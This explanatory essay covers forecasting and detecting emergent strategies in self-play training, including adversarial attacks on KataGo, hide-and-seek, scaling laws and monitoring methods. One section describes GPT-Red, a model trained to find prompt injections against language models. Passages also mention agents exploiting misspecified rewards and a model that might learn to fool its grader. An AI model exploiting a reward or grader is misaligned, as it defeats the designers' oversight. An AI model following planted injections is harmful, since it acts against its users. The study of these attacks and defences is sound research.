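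In sumo, a wrestler who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one wrestler fell over while trying to tackle it. But a dedicated search can also do worse than self-play. Adversaries trained against two other wrestlers won only 62% and 45% of their matches, less than the best opponents from self-play.

### A hidden weakness in a superhuman Go program

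The simulated wrestlers were not especially skilled, which might have explained their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could see its network's evaluation of any position, but not the network's weights.

A new adversary would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early versions and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it reached the latest version, they let KataGo search further ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits.

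Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games, so the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program.

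This time the search found a strategy called the cyclic attack. A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to enclose a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and some of the same researchers later estimated 10%. The adversary trained on about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

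The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several other strong programs. The strategy is more than a fluke sequence of moves, since people can learn and reuse it.

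Wang and colleagues learned of this weakness only after training the adversary. As far as they know, nobody had exploited it before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it. Its creator, David Wu, suggests that the network cannot detect when it has gone all the way round a ring, so it may count the same empty points several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

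### Defences stopped the known attacks but not new ones

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. The table shows the adversary's win rate against these defences and the earlier ones.

| Defence | Against the known attack | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the runner against its adversary | About 10%, down from 87% | At least as high as before retraining |
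| Prohibiting early passes in KataGo | 0% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training KataGo on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% with enough search | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Training KataGo on ring positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| A different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

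Each defence largely stopped the known attack, and none reliably stopped new ones.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on such positions for well over a year, but another adversary still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

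Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that KataGo's compute. At 4,096 visits the adversary won only 4%, so the defence gave some protection.

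The researchers then tested whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness by trying a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently. The new program had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may have little reason to explore positions that expose it.

Like some simulator repairs, the rule against early passing created a new weakness. It sometimes forced KataGo to make a move that lost stones when it should have passed, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

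These defences still increased the computing needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,200 days of computing on one graphics processor to reach a 94% win rate against KataGo when its only defence was the passing rule. They roughly extrapolate that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 version would take about 10,000 days. They think much more training of this kind might mean that exploiting KataGo takes too much computing to be practical.

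### Language models that attack and defend

Recent work applies the idea to language models, usually with both sides learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email and meant to make a model act against its user's wishes. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting attacks and finishing their original task.

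Training the attacker and defender against each other is an autocurriculum. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one type of attack and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early, but some of the more complex ones appeared only later in training. A short trial run would have missed those later attacks, just as a short run of hide-and-seek would have missed box surfing.

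The experiments also suggest that freezing the defender can narrow the attacker's search. Attackers trained against a frozen defender became good mainly at beating that defender, and were more likely to settle on a few types of attack. Training with only one defender often narrowed the search even when the defender was learning. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, it tailored its attacks to each one, and the attacks did not always work on the others.

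Two other papers report different results on how varied the attacks are. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, updated attacker and defender in turn and found that the attacks worked well on other models but became less varied during training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that self-play produced diverse and new attacks, and that its defenders were about 17% more robust than ones trained against a fixed attacker. The two studies used different methods, so it is hard to say why their results differ. If variety does collapse, a designer would need to run several separate searches.

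OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests that used the strongest attacks or whole types of task held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. In another test, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and refine its attacks, but fewer than 4% succeeded. The defence works against some attacks that were not in its training, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, the test that the Go defences failed.

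### Searching before the full run

Before a long training run, a designer using this method has no finished agent to attack. She can instead attack an early checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved partway through training) or a smaller version of the agent. Either attack is useful only if the finished agent has the same weaknesses.

The KataGo experiments give mixed evidence on early checkpoints. The adversary quickly learned to beat a very early checkpoint, which had seen about 0.2% of the final program's training data, but that attack did not work well on later versions. The final attack also did not work well on the early checkpoint. The Go expert attributes this to the weak program's many unnecessary defensive moves, which happened to save its stones. The early checkpoint may already have had the weakness, hidden by its bad play.

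The final attack worked well on a checkpoint trained on about 42% of the data. It also won all 50 games against a larger network that KataGo's developers trained later, before they introduced ring positions. So the weakness persisted once KataGo played well, even in a larger network. But the researchers found the attack by training against versions of KataGo up to the finished program, and then tried it on the earlier checkpoint. Its success there shows that the weakness was already present, but not that a search at that stage would have found it.

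The vision transformer is the best available evidence on smaller versions. It was trained with 2.6% of KataGo's compute and had the same weakness. Training it and its adversary together took about 15% of KataGo's compute, which a designer might find acceptable. However, its adversary was initialized from one that had already learned the cyclic attack against the full KataGo. Nobody in these studies trained an adversary from scratch on the small program and then tried its strategy on the large one, which is the test a designer would need.

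The cyclic attack was therefore probably not foreseeable from a very early checkpoint. It may have been foreseeable from a small but competent program, but the evidence is inconclusive.

A successful search answers two of the four questions by showing that the rules allow a strategy and that it works against this victim. It doesn't show that agents in ordinary self-play will find the strategy, and KataGo did not learn to handle the cyclic attack in 57 million games. The results may therefore give false alarms to a designer who wants to predict what her own agents will do, but they are valuable for learning how other agents could beat hers.

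A self-play run of any size gives an incomplete list of the possible strategies. A dedicated search can add to the list but can't complete it. When Gleave and colleagues attacked the retrained runner, the new adversary won by lying down and tripping it, and this also worked on the original runner. The first search could have found that strategy but returned a different one. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the intermediate programs seemed hard to beat because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the final adversary beat all three.

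## Whether small self-play runs predict larger ones

A designer could run the planned training on a small scale and watch what the agents do, rather than attack a small version of them. Small runs predict playing strength well in several board games, but they predict strategies much less reliably. Some small runs of hide-and-seek never reached ramp defence, and one simplified version would have confirmed the designers' mistaken belief about where new strategies would stop emerging.

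### Playing strength in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Researchers usually measure strength in a game by Elo rating. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead should therefore score about 91%.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, which learns through self-play and uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. Jones then used the results of about 700 million games to rate saved copies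 of the agents.

For each amount of compute, Jones took the rating of the best agent. On every board, this rating is flat at first, while the agents play no better than chance. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and levels off at perfect play. The climb is about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds 500 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 150 points, which gives an expected score of

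1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)) ≈ 0.70

Jones compares this to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this kind of independent sampling as a baseline because it gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The Hex agents gained slightly more for the same increase.

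The compute needed grows by a regular factor as the board gets larger. In Jones's fitted formula, adding one to the board size lowers performance by 430 Elo at a given level of compute, and a tenfold increase in compute raises it by 510. Making up the loss therefore takes 10^(430/510), or about seven, times as much compute. By this rule, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much compute as on a 5 × 5 board. When Jones fitted the formula to small boards only, it accurately predicted the results on larger ones. The error shrank exponentially with each board size added to the fit.

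Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found straight lines in two more games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. A player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, yet the two slopes were nearly identical, and both were less than half as steep as in Hex.

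| | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 500 | 70% |
| Independent sampling | 400 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | About 220 | 59% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference from Hex, though they suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may matter. A designer with a new game therefore can't reuse the slope from an old one and has to fit her own. She also has to train for long enough, because in both games a larger network raised ratings less early in training than later, so very short runs would have understated the benefit of large networks.

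Jones's results also suggest that a designer could estimate how strong a larger agent would be by letting a smaller one search for longer. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with a tenth of the compute could reach the same rating if it searched about 15 times as much before each move. However, two agents with the same rating may play differently.

### Games in which larger agents got worse

Jones did not know beforehand whether playing strength would jump at some level of compute, perhaps because an agent suddenly learned a key idea. No jumps appeared, but Jones warned that this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

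Trends from small self-play runs can fail to predict the results of larger ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of increasing size on Checkers and on Oware, a traditional game in which players capture seeds. Ratings rose along a straight line up to a certain network size, then abruptly fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings earned higher ratings. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further gains at the sizes where ratings fell.

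Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the positions that agents see most often. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players only add pieces, the most common positions come early in a game. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end in the same few positions. In Oware, none of the roughly one hundred most common positions come from late in the game, but among less common positions the late-game share jumps to more than 80%.

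The largest networks had enough capacity to learn these endings, and they predicted the outcome of late positions better than smaller networks did. But they got worse at openings. The largest Oware network improved on early positions at first, then lost some of that knowledge towards the end of training. The loss outweighed the gain because the search can find good moves near the end by brute force, but in openings it depends on what the network has learned.

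A designer could count how often late positions occur in the games of small agents, or work it out from the rules. So a small run might have provided a warning about large networks even though its ratings suggested the opposite. The evidence for this test is thin, because Neumann and Gros compared only four games and noticed the pattern after they had seen the decline. They also call their account of the forgetting hypothetical, and removing late positions from the Oware training data did not solve the problem.

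### Smoothness depends on the measure

Reward may not follow a straight line even when Elo does. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which an agent earns a point for each enemy it destroys and ten more for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only slightly more skill to average 15 or 20. Average reward can therefore jump while skill grows slowly.

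Hilton and colleagues replaced the reward with a measure they call intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in a family needs to earn a given average reward. With this measure, their results followed regular curves in several environments, including a one-on-one version of Dota 2. But the best agents at each level of compute lie on a straight line by definition, so researchers cannot use the measure to predict how much reward a larger run will earn. It is mainly useful for choosing a model size.

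A more recent solution is to rate agents that play alone as if they were opponents. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, using StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. They gave pairs of agents the same 1,024 levels and counted the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner. They then fitted a line to training runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and used it to predict runs with 10 and 100 times as much compute.

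At ten times the compute, the predicted ratings were within 45 Elo of the best results and far more accurate than predictions of average reward. At 100 times, they were about 80 Elo too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected score. The error may keep growing. With model sizes chosen by the fitted formula, the last tenfold increase in compute in Craftax raised the rating by about 123 points, not the 224 implied by the line.

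A designer could still use a forecast this accurate to decide whether a run 100 times as large is worth its cost, but it would not help her predict what the agents will do.

### What smaller runs of hide-and-seek revealed

Hide-and-seek provides better evidence about strategies, because Baker and colleagues trained many smaller and simpler versions and reported how many of the six phases appeared. These versions show what a designer trying to save compute might have seen.

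One way to make a run smaller is to use less experience for each update of the policy. The default setup used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play and reached ramp defence, the fourth phase, after 132.3 million episodes. A batch of 32,000 needed about as many episodes, but with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 the agents never reached that phase. A designer who had compared only the two larger batches would have had no sign that halving the batch again would keep the agents from reaching ramp defence.

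Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the input to a second network, which is used during training to estimate future reward. By default, this network receives the full state of the arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When it received only what the agents could observe, training with the same compute never progressed past ramp use.

A designer can also simplify the environment. The table shows what happened when Baker and colleagues removed sources of variety while keeping the batch size the same.

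| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Inner and outer walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

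Some of these simplifications were harmless. Training still produced box surfing with one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls varied. Without walls, training produced two fewer phases with larger teams and four fewer with one agent per team. This would have been hard to guess in advance, since surfing seems to need a ramp, a box and a fort, and hiders can build a fort without walls.

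Simpler versions of the game can also produce strategies outside the full game's six phases. In two of the settings with only two phases, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. A designer who saw this in a trial might have prepared for shields instead of for seekers surfing on boxes.

The simplified room that later researchers reran is even more misleading. Fixed inner walls enclose one corner, which has one or two doors. The room contains two boxes and one ramp, and agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. The first four phases appeared there, with a slightly different ramp defence in which the hiders pulled the ramp into the enclosed corner and then blocked the doors with the boxes.

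After that, the hiders had the only ramp, and both boxes were locked in the doorways. The seekers couldn't box surf, because that requires a ramp they can reach and a box they can move. A designer who trained agents in this room would have seen ramp defence hold and would probably have become more confident that it was the last stage. The simplified room allowed every strategy she expected but made box surfing, which she hadn't anticipated, impossible.

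Stopping early is the simplest way to save compute. Surfing appeared after 380 million episodes. A run that ended at ramp defence, about a third of the way there, would have missed it, though most people would consider that a generous trial. A run of 38 million episodes would have shown only running, chasing and forts.

### A trend that broke between two sizes of fort

The hide-and-seek variant with eight elongated boxes shows how extrapolation can fail even when only one number changes. Three hiders play two seekers in an empty area. A food pellet lies somewhere in a central square, and when a hider eats it, another appears elsewhere in the square. The hiders earn extra reward for eating, but only while they are all out of sight. They do best by enclosing the whole square.

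Baker and colleagues varied the size of the square. With sides a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build the large fort after about 15 billion samples of experience. With sides a fifth as long, they needed about 45 billion. Suppose a designer had fitted a power law to these two results. Making the sides 1.2 times as long tripled the experience needed, so the exponent is log 3 / log 1.2 ≈ 6. For sides a quarter as long as those of the play area, she would have predicted

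45 billion × (1.25)⁶ ≈ 170 billion samples

The hiders instead settled on ignoring the food and building a small fort around themselves. The designer's forecast of when the expected strategy would appear would have been wrong, because that strategy never appeared.

Two points are a weak basis for a power law, and testing more sizes between a sixth and a fifth might not have helped. The designer needed to know whether the large fort would still beat the small one. The larger square has a perimeter 25% longer, but the hiders have the same eight boxes and the same amount of time. At some size, building around the food either becomes impossible or takes so long to learn that hiding in a small fort earns more reward in the meantime. She could have placed the boxes by hand to check whether they could enclose the food. If they could, she could have used a scripted team to test whether hiders had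 time to place them.

### Why strength can grow smoothly while strategies change abruptly

An Elo rating combines many skills into one number. Suppose a game involves 100 skills, each worth 20 Elo, and an agent acquires each one suddenly. If it acquires 25 with every tenfold increase in compute, its rating rises by 500 points each time, as steeply as in Hex, until it has gained 2,000 points. The steps are so small that the rise looks like a straight line. The line would look the same if the agent acquired the skills in a different order, so a designer cannot use it to predict which skill comes next.

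A similar argument comes from the quantization model, a theory of language models in which a network learns separate skills one after another, starting with the most common. If the skills' frequencies follow a regular pattern, the total error falls smoothly. Neumann and Gros (2024) found partial support for this in board games. AlphaZero's predictions were best for the most common positions, but the error rose gradually with rarity, without the sharp step expected under the theory, perhaps because one position can involve several skills.

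In Craftax, agents changed strategy even though the overall trend was smooth. Zheng and colleagues' agents first learned to fight enemies. With about three times as much compute, they learned to enter a dungeon, which was more rewarding, and stopped fighting on the first level. Until then, both smaller and larger models had rarely entered the dungeon. For a while, a smaller model did better than a larger one, probably because the agents were replacing one skill with another and did not need more capacity. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every environment.

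Competition adds another reason for abrupt change. A counter-strategy earns no reward until the strategy it counters exists, which is why seekers did not learn to surf until hiders locked the ramps away. A small run that stops before such a step does not reward agents for learning the next one. Extrapolating from what they have learned so far is of little use, because the next step would change the task. Where learning is chaotic, even two runs of the same size may reach the steps at different times.

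Elo can also hide a weakness completely. Jones notes that Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. It also fails for KataGo, which beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, which amateurs beat, so no three ratings can fit all the results. A rating can show that a policy has improved, but Baker and colleagues write of their own agents that it cannot show whether the improvement is a new adaptation or a better version of an old skill.

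Abrupt changes can also occur without opponents. In 2022, Alexander Pan and his co-authors studied agents trained on rewards that differed from what the designer wanted. They varied the agents' model size, training time, range of actions and observation noise. More capable agents often scored higher on the reward they were trained on but lower on the true reward, which measured what the designer wanted. In some cases, behaviour changed qualitatively once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tested only agents below the threshold would have had little reason to expect the change.

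Some of the abruptness may come from how people label strategies. A seeker that rides a box halfway to the fort has not succeeded at box surfing, though it has learned part of it. The guard in the courier game also learned the crate trick in stages. A designer who measured how often the crate moved at all might have anticipated the strategy. But these signs appear only once the agents have some reason to try the first step, and a small run may end before then.

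### Extrapolating the training of language models

Developers of language models have a strong reason to forecast reinforcement learning from small runs, because the full runs are so expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the problem. Their models learned mainly to solve mathematics problems, and the researchers measured the share of attempts that passed on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted the formula

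R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it rises.

The formula shows why comparing two methods in a small run can mislead. In an invented example, both methods start at 0.2 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 3,000 hours. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 hours but trails by 0.48 to 0.54 after 16,000. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at small scale can be worse at large scale. A designer can sometimes detect this by fitting the whole curve instead of comparing the latest scores.

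For their own method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours did the same up to 45,000. But these extrapolations cover factors of only two to three, compared with 100 for Zheng and colleagues. The fit also leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours, and some of the alternative settings they tested became unstable after about 4,000 hours, which a curve fitted to a stable run cannot predict.

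Other work extends such forecasts to different model sizes and earlier stages of training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law that predicts how efficiently larger models learn mathematics, and predicts a run's final performance from its early stages. It also finds that the advantage of larger models levels off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning, indicates how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. The amount of pretraining text indicates how fast it will improve.

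These forecasts all predict a model's success rate or reward. If a model learned halfway through a run to fool the grader, its pass rate would keep rising and might stay on the predicted curve. The problems are also fixed, so the task doesn't change as the model improves. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trained against defenders that were also learning, is closer to an autocurriculum. Its more complex attacks appeared only late in training, and a curve of its success rate would not have shown in advance what those attacks would be.

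### A protocol for a pilot study

Small runs can still help anticipate strategies if the designer plans them for that purpose. The following steps are based on the successes and failures above.

1. Before the pilot, record dated forecasts for both the pilot and the full run, and note which results would change your plans.
2. Keep the rules, reward and physics settings of the full run. If you simplify the environment, remove one thing at a time in separate pilots, and check that each strategy on your list is still possible.
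3. Train at three or more scales, each about three times as large as the one before, with several random seeds at each. Vary the batch and the network size separately from the length of training.
4. Fit the ratings from all but the largest pilot and predict the largest. If the prediction fails, don't extrapolate to the full run.
5. Record strategies separately from ratings. For each one, note when it first appears, in how many seeds, and whether partial versions come earlier.
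6. Start some pilots late in the expected sequence. Give the agents opponents who already use the strategy that you think will end the game, and start some episodes partway through a promising chain of actions.

The sixth step matters most for an autocurriculum, because the others mainly show what happens early. In hide-and-seek, the designers could have taken agents that had learned ramp defence, frozen the hiders and trained only the seekers, starting some episodes with a seeker on top of a locked ramp and a free box beside it. The seeker would then only need to step onto the box, grab it and push. This might have revealed box surfing in far fewer than the roughly 250 million further episodes that ordinary training needed, but nobody seems to have tried it.

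Starting the pilot late also requires competent hiders. The designers would first have had to train them for 132 million episodes or write a script that locks the ramps and builds a fort. The script would take less compute, and they knew the defence well enough to write one, since they expected it to be the last stage. But frozen or scripted hiders cannot respond to surfing, so to show what comes next, the pilot would have to continue with both sides learning.

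Deciding when to stop is harder. One rule would be to stop once no new strategy has appeared for twice as long as the longest gap so far. In hide-and-seek, the longest gap before ramp defence was 75 million episodes, between forts and ramp use. The rule would have ended training at about 260 million episodes, 120 million before surfing appeared. To see surfing, the designers would have had to wait 3.6 times the longest earlier gap, and they had no reason to choose that number.

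### What a negative result would justify

If a feared strategy has not appeared by the end of the pilot runs, the designer should first check whether the runs got far enough to test for it. A run with a batch size of 16,000 that never reaches ramp defence is no evidence about surfing, because the seekers never faced the defence that makes surfing worthwhile. Runs in the simplified room are no evidence either, because the seekers had no box to surf on.

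If the conditions were present, the result justifies only the claim that this learner seldom finds the strategy against these opponents in runs of this size. The number of seeds limits how rare the strategy can be shown to be. If it appeared in 63% of such runs, three independent pilots would all miss it about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Ten pilots would all miss it equally often if it appeared in about 26% of runs.

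A claim about the full run needs a further assumption about how likely a pilot is to reveal what a longer run would find. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the full run will produce another strategy, and that if it will, each pilot has a 20% chance of showing it early. After three pilots without it, her estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5) ≈ 0.34

If the strategy depends on the walls and all three pilots left them out, it could not have appeared in the pilots, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

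A late start that fails to produce surfing is stronger evidence. If seekers start beside a free box on top of a locked ramp, train for a long time and still never ride the box, then either the simulator does not allow it or this learner gains little from it against that defence. The designer could reasonably make surfing a low priority for repair. She would still need to repeat the test if she changed the physics, the reward or the hiders' defence, and she should keep watching the full run for strategies she did not think to test.

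## Detecting new strategies while training is under way

A designer can also watch for new strategies during the full training run. If she notices one soon after it appears, she can pause training and decide what to do, even if her forecasts and pilots missed it. Most training runs already record reward, and often Elo ratings, but neither reliably indicates a new strategy.

### Why reward and Elo can miss a new strategy

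In a zero-sum game, each side's reward depends on how well it plays relative to the other, so both can change a great deal while reward stays flat. Suppose the courier from the earlier example gets through in half of all episodes. The guard then learns to wedge the crate whenever it starts near a doorway, which happens in 10% of episodes, and the courier never gets through in those. Over the same period, the courier's success rate in the other episodes rises from 50% to about 56%. Its overall rate is still 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5, so a graph of reward would show no change.

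Changes in reward can also be misleading. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock every box.

In chess, as in hide-and-seek, an Elo rating shows that an agent has improved, but not how. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saved copies of AlphaZero as it learned chess and played them against each other. The copy from training step 64,000 was 365 Elo stronger than the one from step 32,000 in games that began from sharp, tactical openings, and 343 stronger in games from quieter ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, read 100 games between the two copies before he saw the other results, and concluded that they differed mainly in how well they understood king safety.

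### Counting what agents do with objects

Baker and colleagues tracked how far the hide-and-seek agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, measuring the preparation phase separately. Several strategies showed up clearly in these measurements. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation, and when seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more after preparation. Box surfing, however, produced only a slight rise in box movement.

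A slight rise could have many causes, such as seekers dragging boxes around aimlessly, and the statistic recorded distance but not direction. The distance that boxes travel with an agent on top would have been a far better signal, since it should have been close to zero before surfing began. But a designer who thought to measure that would already have partly predicted the strategy. Baker and colleagues warn that good statistics will become harder to design, and take more work, as environments grow.

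She could get round this by reusing the list of 36 combinations of action, target and position from the section on hide-and-seek, and counting how often each one occurs during training. If a combination's count rises above zero, it is worth investigating, even if she has no idea why an agent would use that combination. This method would probably have detected surfing.

A side task can also serve as a rough indicator that strategies have changed, though it doesn't identify the new strategy. In one variant, hiders could eat food while they were all out of sight. They ate less as the seekers learned to chase and more once they had forts. Consumption levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, then rose again when the hiders learned to defend against them.

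A computer can watch such statistics with a change-point test, which looks for the moment when a series of numbers starts to behave differently. One standard version keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest value, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for noise. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose boxes normally move 2.0 metres per episode and surfing raises this to 2.1. With k = 0.05, S grows by about 0.05 at each check, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm after about ten checks.

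The test can therefore detect even a slight rise if μ is stable. In an autocurriculum it usually isn't, because agents keep getting better at what they already do. The designer has to update μ during training, and if she updates it too quickly, the test will treat a new strategy that emerges gradually as normal.

She also still has to choose x. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem in physics, where researchers look for a quantity that jumps at a transition, as density does when water boils. The paper adapts statistical methods that need little prior knowledge of the system and uses them to find abrupt changes in what a language model writes. Such a method might flag a change that nobody had thought to measure, but a person would still have to work out what it was.

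### Testing saved copies on other tasks

Another approach is to test saved copies of the agents on tasks that need a particular skill. Baker and colleagues built five such tests from the same kinds of objects as hide-and-seek. They briefly trained a policy from each of the six phases on every test except the counting test, where they froze the policy and trained only a small add-on to read out its answer.

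| Test | What the agent had to do | Result across the six phases |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and return to the start | Improved with every phase; phase 6 did 20% better than phase 1 |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and report how many went each way | Very good in phase 1, much worse later |
| Building tasks | Put boxes on marked spots, or build a shelter around a cylinder | Little relation to phase |

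In the building test, agents from phase 1, which had never used a tool, learned to build about as well as agents that had been making forts for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the fort-building skill was too entangled with the rest of the policy for the agents to reuse it elsewhere. A poor score on a transfer test is therefore weak evidence that agents lack a strategy in the game they trained on.

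The counting result is a reason to test agents during training as well as at the end. A saved copy from phase 1 could still count well, but someone who tested only the finished agents would not have known that earlier ones had this ability.

### Grouping similar episodes

Clustering doesn't require researchers to name behaviours in advance. A program measures how different each pair of episodes is and groups similar ones together, so a new strategy should appear as a new group. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) applied this to 25,000 episodes, saved at regular intervals from 50 training runs in which agents learned to move towards hills. One group contained early episodes, before the agents had settled on a hill, and others matched particular agents' preferences for particular hills.

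The number of groups can become unmanageable in a richer environment. *Learning from the Test* (2026) clustered the behaviour of trained agents in situations that made them fail. It found three or four patterns in MountainCar, where an agent drives a car out of a valley, but hundreds in Walker2D, where it controls a two-legged body. Most of these are probably small variations in gait rather than strategies.

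The program can also miss a new strategy, depending on how it measures difference. If it compared only the agents' positions on the floor, a seeker riding a box to the fort would look much like one that walked there.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) clusters the steps of language-model agents instead of whole episodes. It turns each task into a map of common situations and each attempt into a path through that map. Steps that fit no group go into a single outlier category. A designer looking for new strategies might benefit from watching that category, since the first few uses of a new strategy would probably end up there.

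### Looking inside the network

A designer can also test whether a network has started to represent a concept before looking for it in play. McGrath and colleagues did this with probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a fact about a chess position from the network's internal activity. For activity z, a probe computes w · z + b, and the researchers chose w and b to predict a concept such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They drew more than a hundred concepts from chess theory and Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and fitted separate probes to each of the network's 20 blocks at many points in training.

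If a probe predicts a concept well on positions that were not used to fit it, the network contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. The researchers also fitted probes to the raw board position and to random numbers, to check that the probe's accuracy depended on the network's own computation.

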